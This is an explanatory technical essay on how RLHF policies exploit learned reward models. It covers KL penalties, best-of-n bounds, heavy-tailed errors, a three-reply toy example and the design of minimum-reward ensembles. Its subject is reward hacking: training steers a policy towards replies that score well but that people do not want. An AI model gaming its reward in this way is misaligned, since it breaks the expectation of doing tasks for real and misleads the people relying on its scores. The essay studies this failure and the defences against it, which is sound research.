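# KL penalties combined with minimum-reward ensembles in reinforcement learning from human feedback

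## How a policy comes to exploit its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is appealing partly because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer that a model could imitate.

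The reward model is the weak point because it only approximates human judgement. A language model trained hard enough against it will produce replies that score well but that people do not want. Researchers often combine two defences against this. A KL penalty reduces the language model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. A minimum-reward ensemble replaces the single reward model with several and uses only the lowest of their scores.

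### From comparisons to a trained policy

In RLHF, a language model is called a policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Training usually starts with a policy that has already learned from written demonstrations, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy. Developers then collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people which is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 such comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts.

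The comparisons train a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer the developers have swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability the formula gives to the choices people made.

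The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every reply to one prompt changes nothing, so two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well but have different zero points. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that with several, it makes the lowest score meaningless unless training also fixes the zero point.

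One of the two common ways to use the finished reward model is best-of-n, which draws n replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this method depends heavily on the quality of the reward model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy generates a batch of replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to better scores than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Stiennon and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one choice, but gave the reward only once, for the whole summary. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, but many small updates can still take it far from the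 reference policy.

### Why training finds the errors

Developers care about the true reward, meaning how people would judge a reply if asked, but training maximises the proxy reward, which is a learned score. Measuring the gap between them takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these by running a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold reward model labels comparisons between replies, and a proxy reward model learns from those labels. The gold reward model then scores the policy's replies, and these scores are the true reward by definition within the simulation.

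Some of the gap would appear even if the proxy's errors were pure noise, because selecting replies with high scores also favors replies whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that for each one-point rise in the proxy reward, the expected true reward then rises by the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, a reply that scores four points above average on the proxy is on average only two points better than average in true reward.

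But in that model, true reward still rises with proxy reward, only by a smaller amount, so the model cannot produce a decline in true reward. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline, and concluded that either the noise has some other distribution or another process is involved.

The obvious candidate explanation is distribution shift. A reward model is accurate on replies like those in its training data, but the labellers' comparisons barely constrain its scores for replies unlike any they read. Training steers the policy towards unfamiliar replies whose scores are too high. Scores that are too low do little damage, because training steers the policy away from those replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) described the problem early on and tried to correct it directly by collecting new comparisons from the policy as it changed. This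 helped with summaries but made little difference on simpler style tasks, and it requires labellers throughout training. If the reward model stays fixed, another method has to limit the effect of its errors.

Stiennon and colleagues tested two of their reward models, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.7 billion, on pairs of summaries in which one was plainly worse. When the pair was a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%. The smaller model did worse on another test, in which the researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. It scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter for the larger model.

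Both models were also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the reward models scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. A policy can therefore gain reward from either model by writing more, even if the extra words add nothing. The trained policies did write longer summaries. Some of the extra length was legitimate, since the labellers also preferred longer summaries within the task's length limit, and the policies kept most of their advantage after a correction for length.

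A second reward model might catch the doubled title and the stray question. But both models share the bias towards length, so comparing their scores does not reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues give a starker example from a chat assistant, a long-winded reply that never answers the user but that all of their reward models scored as good.

Errors can also come from the labels. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained became "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. The labellers liked the results, but some had been treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model that learns this shortcut is predicting its labellers correctly, so training more reward models on the same labels would probably reproduce the shortcut in each of them.

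As optimisation proceeds, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward typically rises for a while, flattens, and then often falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this pattern by having human judges compare samples from policies trained with weaker and weaker restraint. The samples improved under light optimisation and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the judges' preferences. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation for both PPO and best-of-n. Researchers call the stretch where proxy reward rises while true reward stalls or falls overoptimization, or exploitation of the reward model. "Exploitation" doesn't imply that the policy intends anything, only that training raises the probability of whatever scores well.

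### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

The usual horizontal axis of that curve, and the basis of the first defence, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: take a reply that the trained policy produces, work out how many times more likely it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the trained policy's replies. With π for the trained policy and π_ref for the reference policy,

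KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A trained policy that gives A 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this case. Now suppose the reference policy gives B only once in a million times. A policy that always gives B then has a divergence of 13.8 nats. Reweighting replies that were already common therefore produces a much smaller divergence than making a rare reply routine.

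The KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. For each reply, PPO receives r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] in place of r(x, y), and the average deduction over the policy's replies is β times the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty with a learned reward in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues use it both to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of reply and to keep its replies similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second purpose depends on the reference policy's replies resembling the comparison data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the comparisons generally come from some other source, in which case staying near the reference policy does not guarantee staying where the reward model is accurate.

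For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the distance with a formula:

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can rank every possible reply by reward and describe each by its position between 0 and 1. If no single reply has much probability, a random draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, reaching about 5.9 nats at a thousand draws.

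Many papers treat this formula as an equality, but it is only an upper bound, and the true divergence can be smaller. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and gives a counterexample to equality with two possible replies. If A and B are equally likely and A has the higher reward, best-of-4 returns A in 15 cases out of 16. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence stays below ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula rises without limit. The bound is nearly exact when n is small enough that the same reply is unlikely to be drawn twice. It is reasonable to assume this for paragraphs of free text, but not for yes-or-no answers.

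Gao and colleagues found that PPO moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for a comparable effect, and they warn against using KL to compare how much each one optimises.

How far a policy can usefully move in KL distance depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified setting in which the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed a multiple of roughly √min(K, log M), where K is the KL distance and M is the number of comparisons. (Their exact bound also includes a factor for how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) Since the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from a thousand comparisons to a million about doubles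 it and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%. Such a ceiling explains why true reward levels off, but does not by itself explain why it then falls, which also requires the reward model to be wrong about the replies the policy comes to produce.

### The combined objective

The second defence trains an ensemble: k reward models, called members, with scores r₁ to r_k, which usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained policies on the lowest member score together with a KL penalty. In full, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

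E[ min_i r_i(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where prompts x come from the training set, replies y come from π, and the divergence is an average over prompts. The minimum applies to each reply separately, so different members can set the reward for different replies.

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble should keep the policy from gaining reward through an error that at least one member does not make. The KL penalty should keep the policy close to replies on which the members' scores are still informative, which should also limit how far it can exploit errors that all members share.

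No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether the combination reduces this exploitation. Theory can establish what a penalty or a minimum must do under given assumptions about the errors, but not whether real reward models satisfy those assumptions. Simulations with a gold reward model make it easy to trace the whole curve of reward against optimization, but they treat one network's scores as the truth. Experiments on human preference data include the errors that real labels produce, although another model often does the final grading. Only comparisons with other remedies can show whether using several reward models and a penalty is worth the added computation.

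## Why a KL penalty holds back improvement as well as exploitation, in theory

The KL penalty is easiest to understand with a single reward model, because the objective then has an exact solution that shows what changing β can and cannot do.

### The policy that the penalty selects

Fix a prompt x and look for the policy that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). If training could set the probability of every reply freely, the best policy would be

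π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies and makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this formula, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

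E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. When we compare two replies, Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

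A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by about 7.4 at β = 0.5, 2.7 at β = 1, and 1.6 at β = 2.

The proxy reward r is the true reward r* plus an error e, so the factor exp(r/β) equals exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β). A larger β weakens the effects of the true reward and the error in the same proportion, so no choice of β suppresses only the error. At every β, the reply with the highest proxy reward has the largest factor.

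Replacing the reference policy partway through training does not avoid this, at least at the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a procedure that trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β), so k rounds give the same policy as one round with β/k. In the paper's experiments, the proxy reward behaved as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with the smaller β. So the path of training matters too, and a real network trained for a limited time may not reach the optimum that the closed form describes.

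### An illustration with three replies

The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A prompt has three possible replies. A is an ordinary answer, G is a good one, and E exploits the reward model. Their reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it is right about A and G and badly wrong about E. The closed form gives these results:

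| β | A | G | E | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reference policy | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 7 | 88.3% | 10.2% | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 0.26 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 0.63 | −0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 2.28 | −1.32 | 2.84 |

Compared with the reference policy, β = 1 doubles the probability of the good reply but makes the exploit fifteen times as likely. By β = 0.5, the exploit has also begun to take probability from the good reply. Expected true reward peaks at about 0.072 near β = 7, barely above its value under the reference policy. If the reward model had scored E correctly, β = 0.5 would have raised expected true reward to 0.42. Using β = 7 to limit the exploit gives up more than 99% of that gain.

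As 1/β increases, the expected true reward of π* changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and proxy reward among the replies of the current π*. Loosening the penalty therefore helps as long as replies with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher true reward. In the example, this covariance is slightly positive at the reference, reaches zero near β = 7, where expected true reward peaks, and is negative for smaller β. A developer could use the covariance to decide when to stop loosening the penalty, but measuring it requires the true reward. The proxy reward can't be used to locate the peak, because it rises all the way down the table.

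The penalty would do much better in this example if the exploit were rarer. If E had a reference probability of one in a million and A took up the difference, β = 0.25 would give an expected true reward of about 0.77, because E would remain uncommon even after a large multiplier. So the penalty can separate good replies from exploits when exploits are sufficiently rare under the reference policy. But it does this because the exploits are rare, and it would hold back an equally rare good reply with the same score just as much.

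### How much reward a given divergence allows

The same symmetry holds well beyond three replies. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds how far any policy can move an average, given its KL divergence from the reference. Let X be any number attached to a reply. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for replies from the reference policy,

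log E_ref[exp(λ(X − E_ref[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ,

which roughly means that its tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For every policy π with finite divergence, we then have

|E_π[X] − E_ref[X]| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, by which λ(E_π[X] − E_ref[X]) is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm on the left of the definition above. Replacing that logarithm with its upper bound λ²σ²/2 and dividing by λ gives a bound on E_π[X] − E_ref[X], which λ = √(2 · KL)/σ minimizes.

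If the true reward and the reward model's error are both sub-Gaussian, each with its own σ, the gain in each is at most its σ times the square root of twice the divergence. If σ is one point for both, a divergence of half a nat allows a gain of up to one point in each, and eight nats allow up to four. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves both limits and leaves their ratio unchanged. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm cannot exceed such a limit, because it depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy.

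These are only upper bounds, and two policies at the same divergence can differ greatly in quality. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the optimal policy raises the average true reward by σ_true²/β and the average error by σ_error²/β. Average true reward then never falls, however weak the penalty. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pure noise. With errors of this kind, a developer who cares only about average true reward should therefore make β as small as possible.

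Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the true reward and the error are independent, that both have light tails (the chance of an extreme value falls off at least exponentially), and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

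The doubtful assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of true reward. The weaker assumption that they average zero at every level of quality cannot replace it. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right about replies more than one standard deviation from the average, and its errors on the rest average zero with a standard deviation of two. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling replies with large positive errors. However high the score threshold, the replies that exceed it are on average no more than about one standard deviation better than the average reply.

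Mroueh's account of why true reward eventually falls makes the dependence explicit. It supposes that the reward model overestimates replies by more and more as policies drift from the reference. The ceiling on the gain in true reward then becomes

σ · √(2K) − δ · K′,

where K is the divergence of the trained policy, K′ is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward at the same β, and δ measures how fast the overestimation grows. If K and K′ are about equal, this ceiling rises, peaks at a divergence of σ²/(2δ²), and comes down again. That resembles the curve seen in simulations, but the growing overestimation is an assumption taken from those simulations, so the argument doesn't explain where it comes from. It does show how much the right amount of restraint depends on the reward model. Doubling δ cuts the best divergence to a quarter, and nothing in the KL term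 reveals δ.

### When errors have heavy tails

The square-root bound limits exploitation only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t.

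The construction moves a tiny amount of probability onto replies with very high scores. For a threshold t, it gives the replies that score above t a total probability of c/t, so they contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(X > t)], which goes to zero as t grows if the score X has a heavy tail.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and c = 10. Replies that score above t then average 1.5t, so the gain is larger than the guaranteed minimum of ten points. Giving 1% of the probability to replies that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15 points and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Giving 0.001% to replies that score above a million also raises the average by about 15 points, but raises the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, either change would raise the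 KL divergence by about ten nats.

In this case, if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference level as the KL divergence vanishes, so the proxy reward can rise without limit while the replies are, on average, no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed-form optimum is also undefined, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β.

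The result holds even if the error and the true reward are dependent, but it requires the true reward to be light-tailed and the errors to make the proxy heavy-tailed. It also assumes that each step appends a token and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which are true of text generation. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible replies, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The concern is rewards that look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

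The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β during training. Once rare exploits account for most of the proxy reward, they argue, a policy held to a fixed KL divergence can gain more of it by making the exploits more extreme than by keeping its other replies good. Their argument is informal and concerns a toy model.

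Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails: an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that generating it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

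The evidence is consistent with light tails, and catastrophic Goodhart doesn't seem to describe these two models. But this is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the researchers inferred the tails of the error from those of the reward, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts. Passing the reward through a bounded function would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it would also ignore any real differences between extreme outcomes.

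If tails are usually light, something else must explain the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, as in the three-reply example. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF so far.

### The case for the penalty

Defenders of the penalty can fairly answer that it was never meant to identify errors. It takes little extra work, since developers already have the reference policy and need only compute the probability it gives each reply, with no extra reward models or new labels. Besides keeping replies close to the reward model's training data, the penalty keeps them close to language of known, reasonable quality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

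Korbak and colleagues make a stronger argument, which would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. In practice it leads to repetitive and less fluent text, and they cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. We would not want a language model to produce only one text, even if that text were the best. With the penalty, every reply the reference policy could produce remains possible, and replies with equal rewards keep their original relative frequencies.

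Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for summarization and translation, which may seem to need only one good output. They say that the distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods that draw on many outputs often do better than choosing the single most probable one.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the reference policy is a prior over replies. Suppose the probability that a reply y is "optimal" is exp(r(x, y)/β), with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood and renormalises, which gives exactly π*. By the identity above, training with the penalty finds the policy closest to that posterior. A larger β means a stronger penalty and weaker evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update, while at the other extreme the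 update treats the evidence as certain.

This reading is attractive because it derives from first principles a penalty that might otherwise look like a patch. It also distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. But the evidence comes from the reward model, and updating correctly on false evidence leads to a false conclusion. In the three-reply example, the policy that chooses the exploit 72% of the time is the correct posterior at β = 0.5. The Bayesian reading therefore justifies the form of the penalty but doesn't settle how far to trust the reward, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

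### Distance is not error

The main objection to a KL penalty is that it depends on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so it discourages real improvements as well as mistakes. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain type of reply 1% of the time. A policy that produces only that type, keeping the relative frequencies within it, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points of reward. This penalty is the same whether the replies are correct solutions that the reference policy rarely produces or empty replies that the reward model scores highly.

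*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for developers in terms of the reference policy. Keeping a policy close to a mediocre reference keeps it mediocre, but letting it move further away allows it to exploit the proxy. The penalty works best when there is least to fix, either because the reference policy is already good or because the proxy is accurate enough to need little restraint.

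Staying close to the reference policy does not always prevent exploitation either. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies training that continues from the best policy found so far, points out that the usual KL penalty directly penalizes a policy for producing replies that are unlikely under the reference, but not for dropping replies that the reference would have given. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a modest penalty if the reference already takes those shortcuts fairly often. A penalty as strong as β = 1, by contrast, acted uniformly against every change in the paper's experiments.

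Penalizing the χ² divergence instead of KL can fix part of this problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a result by Huang and colleagues that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that KL cannot. The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of (π/π_ref − 1)². Because it squares the probability ratio where KL takes a logarithm, it penalizes making a rare reply common much more heavily. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the χ² divergence. That rules out the heavy-tail catastrophe whenever the error has a finite variance. But the same inequality also limits the gain in true reward, so the penalty still holds back improvement as well as exploitation.

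Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that a developer should correct the reward itself. They grant that keeping the policy near a reference can be useful, but object that it suppresses valuable improvement and hides the question of what training ought to optimise. Their algorithm has no explicit KL penalty. It changes the reward to allow for possible errors, and uses the KL divergence only to judge how large those errors might have become.

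*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines how much a better-designed penalty of the same kind could achieve. It uses a simpler setting, where an automatic checker gives each reply a reward of 0 or 1 and sometimes accepts a wrong one. The closed form multiplies the reference probability of every accepted reply to a given prompt by the same factor, whether the reply is right or wrong. So for any prompt and any β, wrong replies make up the same share of accepted replies as they do under the reference policy.

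That share can still drift during training, and Moya and colleagues bound how far the probability of an accepted error can move. In an idealised model of training that starts at the reference policy, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance rate. The probability of an accepted error then changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the checker initially accepts two thirds of replies, guaranteeing a change of at most five percentage points requires a β of about 67, on a reward scale of only 0 to 1. The bound is loose, and a much smaller β may be enough in practice. However, the bound applies equally to correct replies, so a penalty strong enough to give this guarantee also prevents their probability from rising by more than five points.

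Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts and the policy's own probabilities can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct replies. Suppose that, among the replies the checker accepts, the correct ones were wrong and the wrong ones were correct. The verdicts and the training would be the same, so an update that helped in the first case would do harm in the second. This is a worst-case result, and they note that a penalty may still succeed on particular tasks. A guarantee requires further information about which high-scoring replies are wrong. Their own method gets this information by auditing a sample of replies, while in an ensemble, disagreements between the reward models may provide it.

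## How the ensemble is built and joined to the KL penalty

An ensemble of five identical reward models would give no more information than one model, so the members have to differ. Each member must still judge replies well, and most ways of making them differ either reduce accuracy or require more computation.

### Making the members differ

Changing the random seed is the least compute-intensive way to make the ensemble's members differ. The seed sets the initial weights of the scoring head (the new output layer) and the order of the training comparisons. Coste and colleagues varied only the seed, training all five members from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons with the same settings.

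Changing only the random seed can produce some variety among reward models. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which deals with sequences of actions rather than text, reports that different seeds were enough to give a diverse set of reward functions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on top of one frozen language model, Gemma-2B. On four sets of test replies, the average variance between the heads' scores was above 4, a standard deviation of more than two points. Some of that spread may be harmless, because two heads can have different zero points and still rank the replies in the same order.

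A pretrained language model needs relatively few comparisons to become a reward model because it already represents so much about language. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) suspect that ensemble members that stay close to the same pretrained model also stay close to each other, and so fail to disagree where they should.

The developer can also train each member on different comparisons. In bagging (bootstrap aggregating), each member's training set is made by drawing N times at random, with replacement, from the N available comparisons. A given comparison has a 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N chance of being drawn at least once, or about 63% for large N, so each member misses a different set of roughly 37% of the data. If an error comes from a few odd comparisons, some members may be trained without them.

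In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used bagging to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. By default, they trained three reward predictors on separate bootstrap samples, normalised each predictor's output, and averaged the results. They also used disagreement between the predictors to choose which clips to show people next, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. They did not take the minimum, so their results provide little evidence about how well bagging protects against exploitation.

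Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the comparisons instead of using bagging, arguing that training on fewer leads to higher validation loss (error on comparisons held back from training) and worse performance. They cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which found that bagging made its networks' predictions worse, while random initial weights and shuffled data were enough for good results. The paper's explanation is that training a deep network can end in many different solutions, so a new random seed is enough to produce a different network.

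Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured how bagging affects the accuracy of image classifiers. On one standard set of images, a single network was right 77.1% of the time, an ensemble of four networks with different seeds 80.7%, and an ensemble of four bagged networks with the same initial weights 78.4%. On a larger set, five bagged networks of one design reached 55.0%, below the 58.9% of a single network, while five networks with different seeds reached 64.1%. Training on 63% of the smaller set without duplicates reduced accuracy by about as much as bagging did, so Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing examples rather than the repeated ones.

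These tests measure how accurate the averaged prediction is, but for a minimum-reward ensemble it also matters whether the members disagree when they are wrong. Gleave and Irving compared seeds with data subsets on this point. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and used it as an oracle to label data for the ensembles, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. All members had different initial heads. In the bootstrapped ensembles, each member also gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, with equal probability, so it learned from about half of them.

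Gleave and Irving then calculated the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the size of the ensemble's error. It tended to be slightly higher with bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The number of members mattered more. In the best case, the correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, which explains only about 13% of the variation in error. They didn't train a policy on these ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show which kind would better prevent exploitation. My guess is that lost accuracy matters more when the ensemble takes the minimum score than when it takes the average, since one weak member can set the reward for any reply it scores too low.

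Disjoint subsets separate the members further because no two share a comparison, but each of five members would then have only a fifth of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons between two reward models, using one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both models came from the same pretraining data, which Eisenstein and colleagues think may have hidden part of the problem.

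To vary the pretraining as well, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed determined a model's initial weights and which part of the text corpus it saw, since no run covered the whole corpus. They then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them build ensembles whose members came from either the same pretraining run or different ones. Separate pretraining produced more disagreement between members and better ensembles, but the members still shared some errors.

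Those T5 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same corpus. Members from different model families would differ in both. Members trained on labels from different groups of people could also disagree about mistakes in the labels themselves, such as treating copied text as a sign of accuracy. That disagreement would be harder to interpret, though, because the groups may want different things. The minimum would then favour replies that neither group dislikes, even if the developer did not intend that.

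### Putting the scores on one scale

The Bradley-Terry formula does not fix the zero point of each member's scores, so adding a constant C(x) to all of one member's scores for a prompt x can change which member's score is lowest and therefore sets the reward.

Suppose member 1 gives a good reply 2 points and an exploit 4, while member 2 gives them 2 and −1. The minimum is 2 for the good reply and −1 for the exploit, so training favours the good reply. If ten points are added to both of member 2's scores, they become 12 and 9. Member 2 still scores the good reply three points higher, but both minimums now come from member 1, so training favours the exploit, 4 to 2. Subtracting ten points instead would make member 2's score the lowest both times and reduce the ensemble to that one model. The constant can vary with the prompt, so the member that sets the minimum can also vary, regardless of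 which one is right.

The median has the same weakness, and penalties on disagreement can do worse. If member 2 scores the good reply 12 and the exploit 9, the variance between members is 25 for the good reply and 6.25 for the exploit, so a variance penalty is four times as large for the good reply. Only the mean avoids this weakness, because adding a constant to one member's scores raises the mean by the same amount for every reply to the prompt.

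Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom during training. If J(r) is the average log probability that the reward model gives to the labellers' choices, they maximise

J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. The first term depends on the difference between the two scores and the second on their sum. A pair with scores of 7 and 5 can therefore move to 1 and −1, which removes the penalty without changing the predicted choice. Across the training data, zero comes to mean roughly the midpoint of a typical pair.

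A large η could do harm by pulling the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, even when both replies in one pair are better than both replies in another. Reward models trained on ratings of single replies, for example for toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine these models' scores without adjustment.

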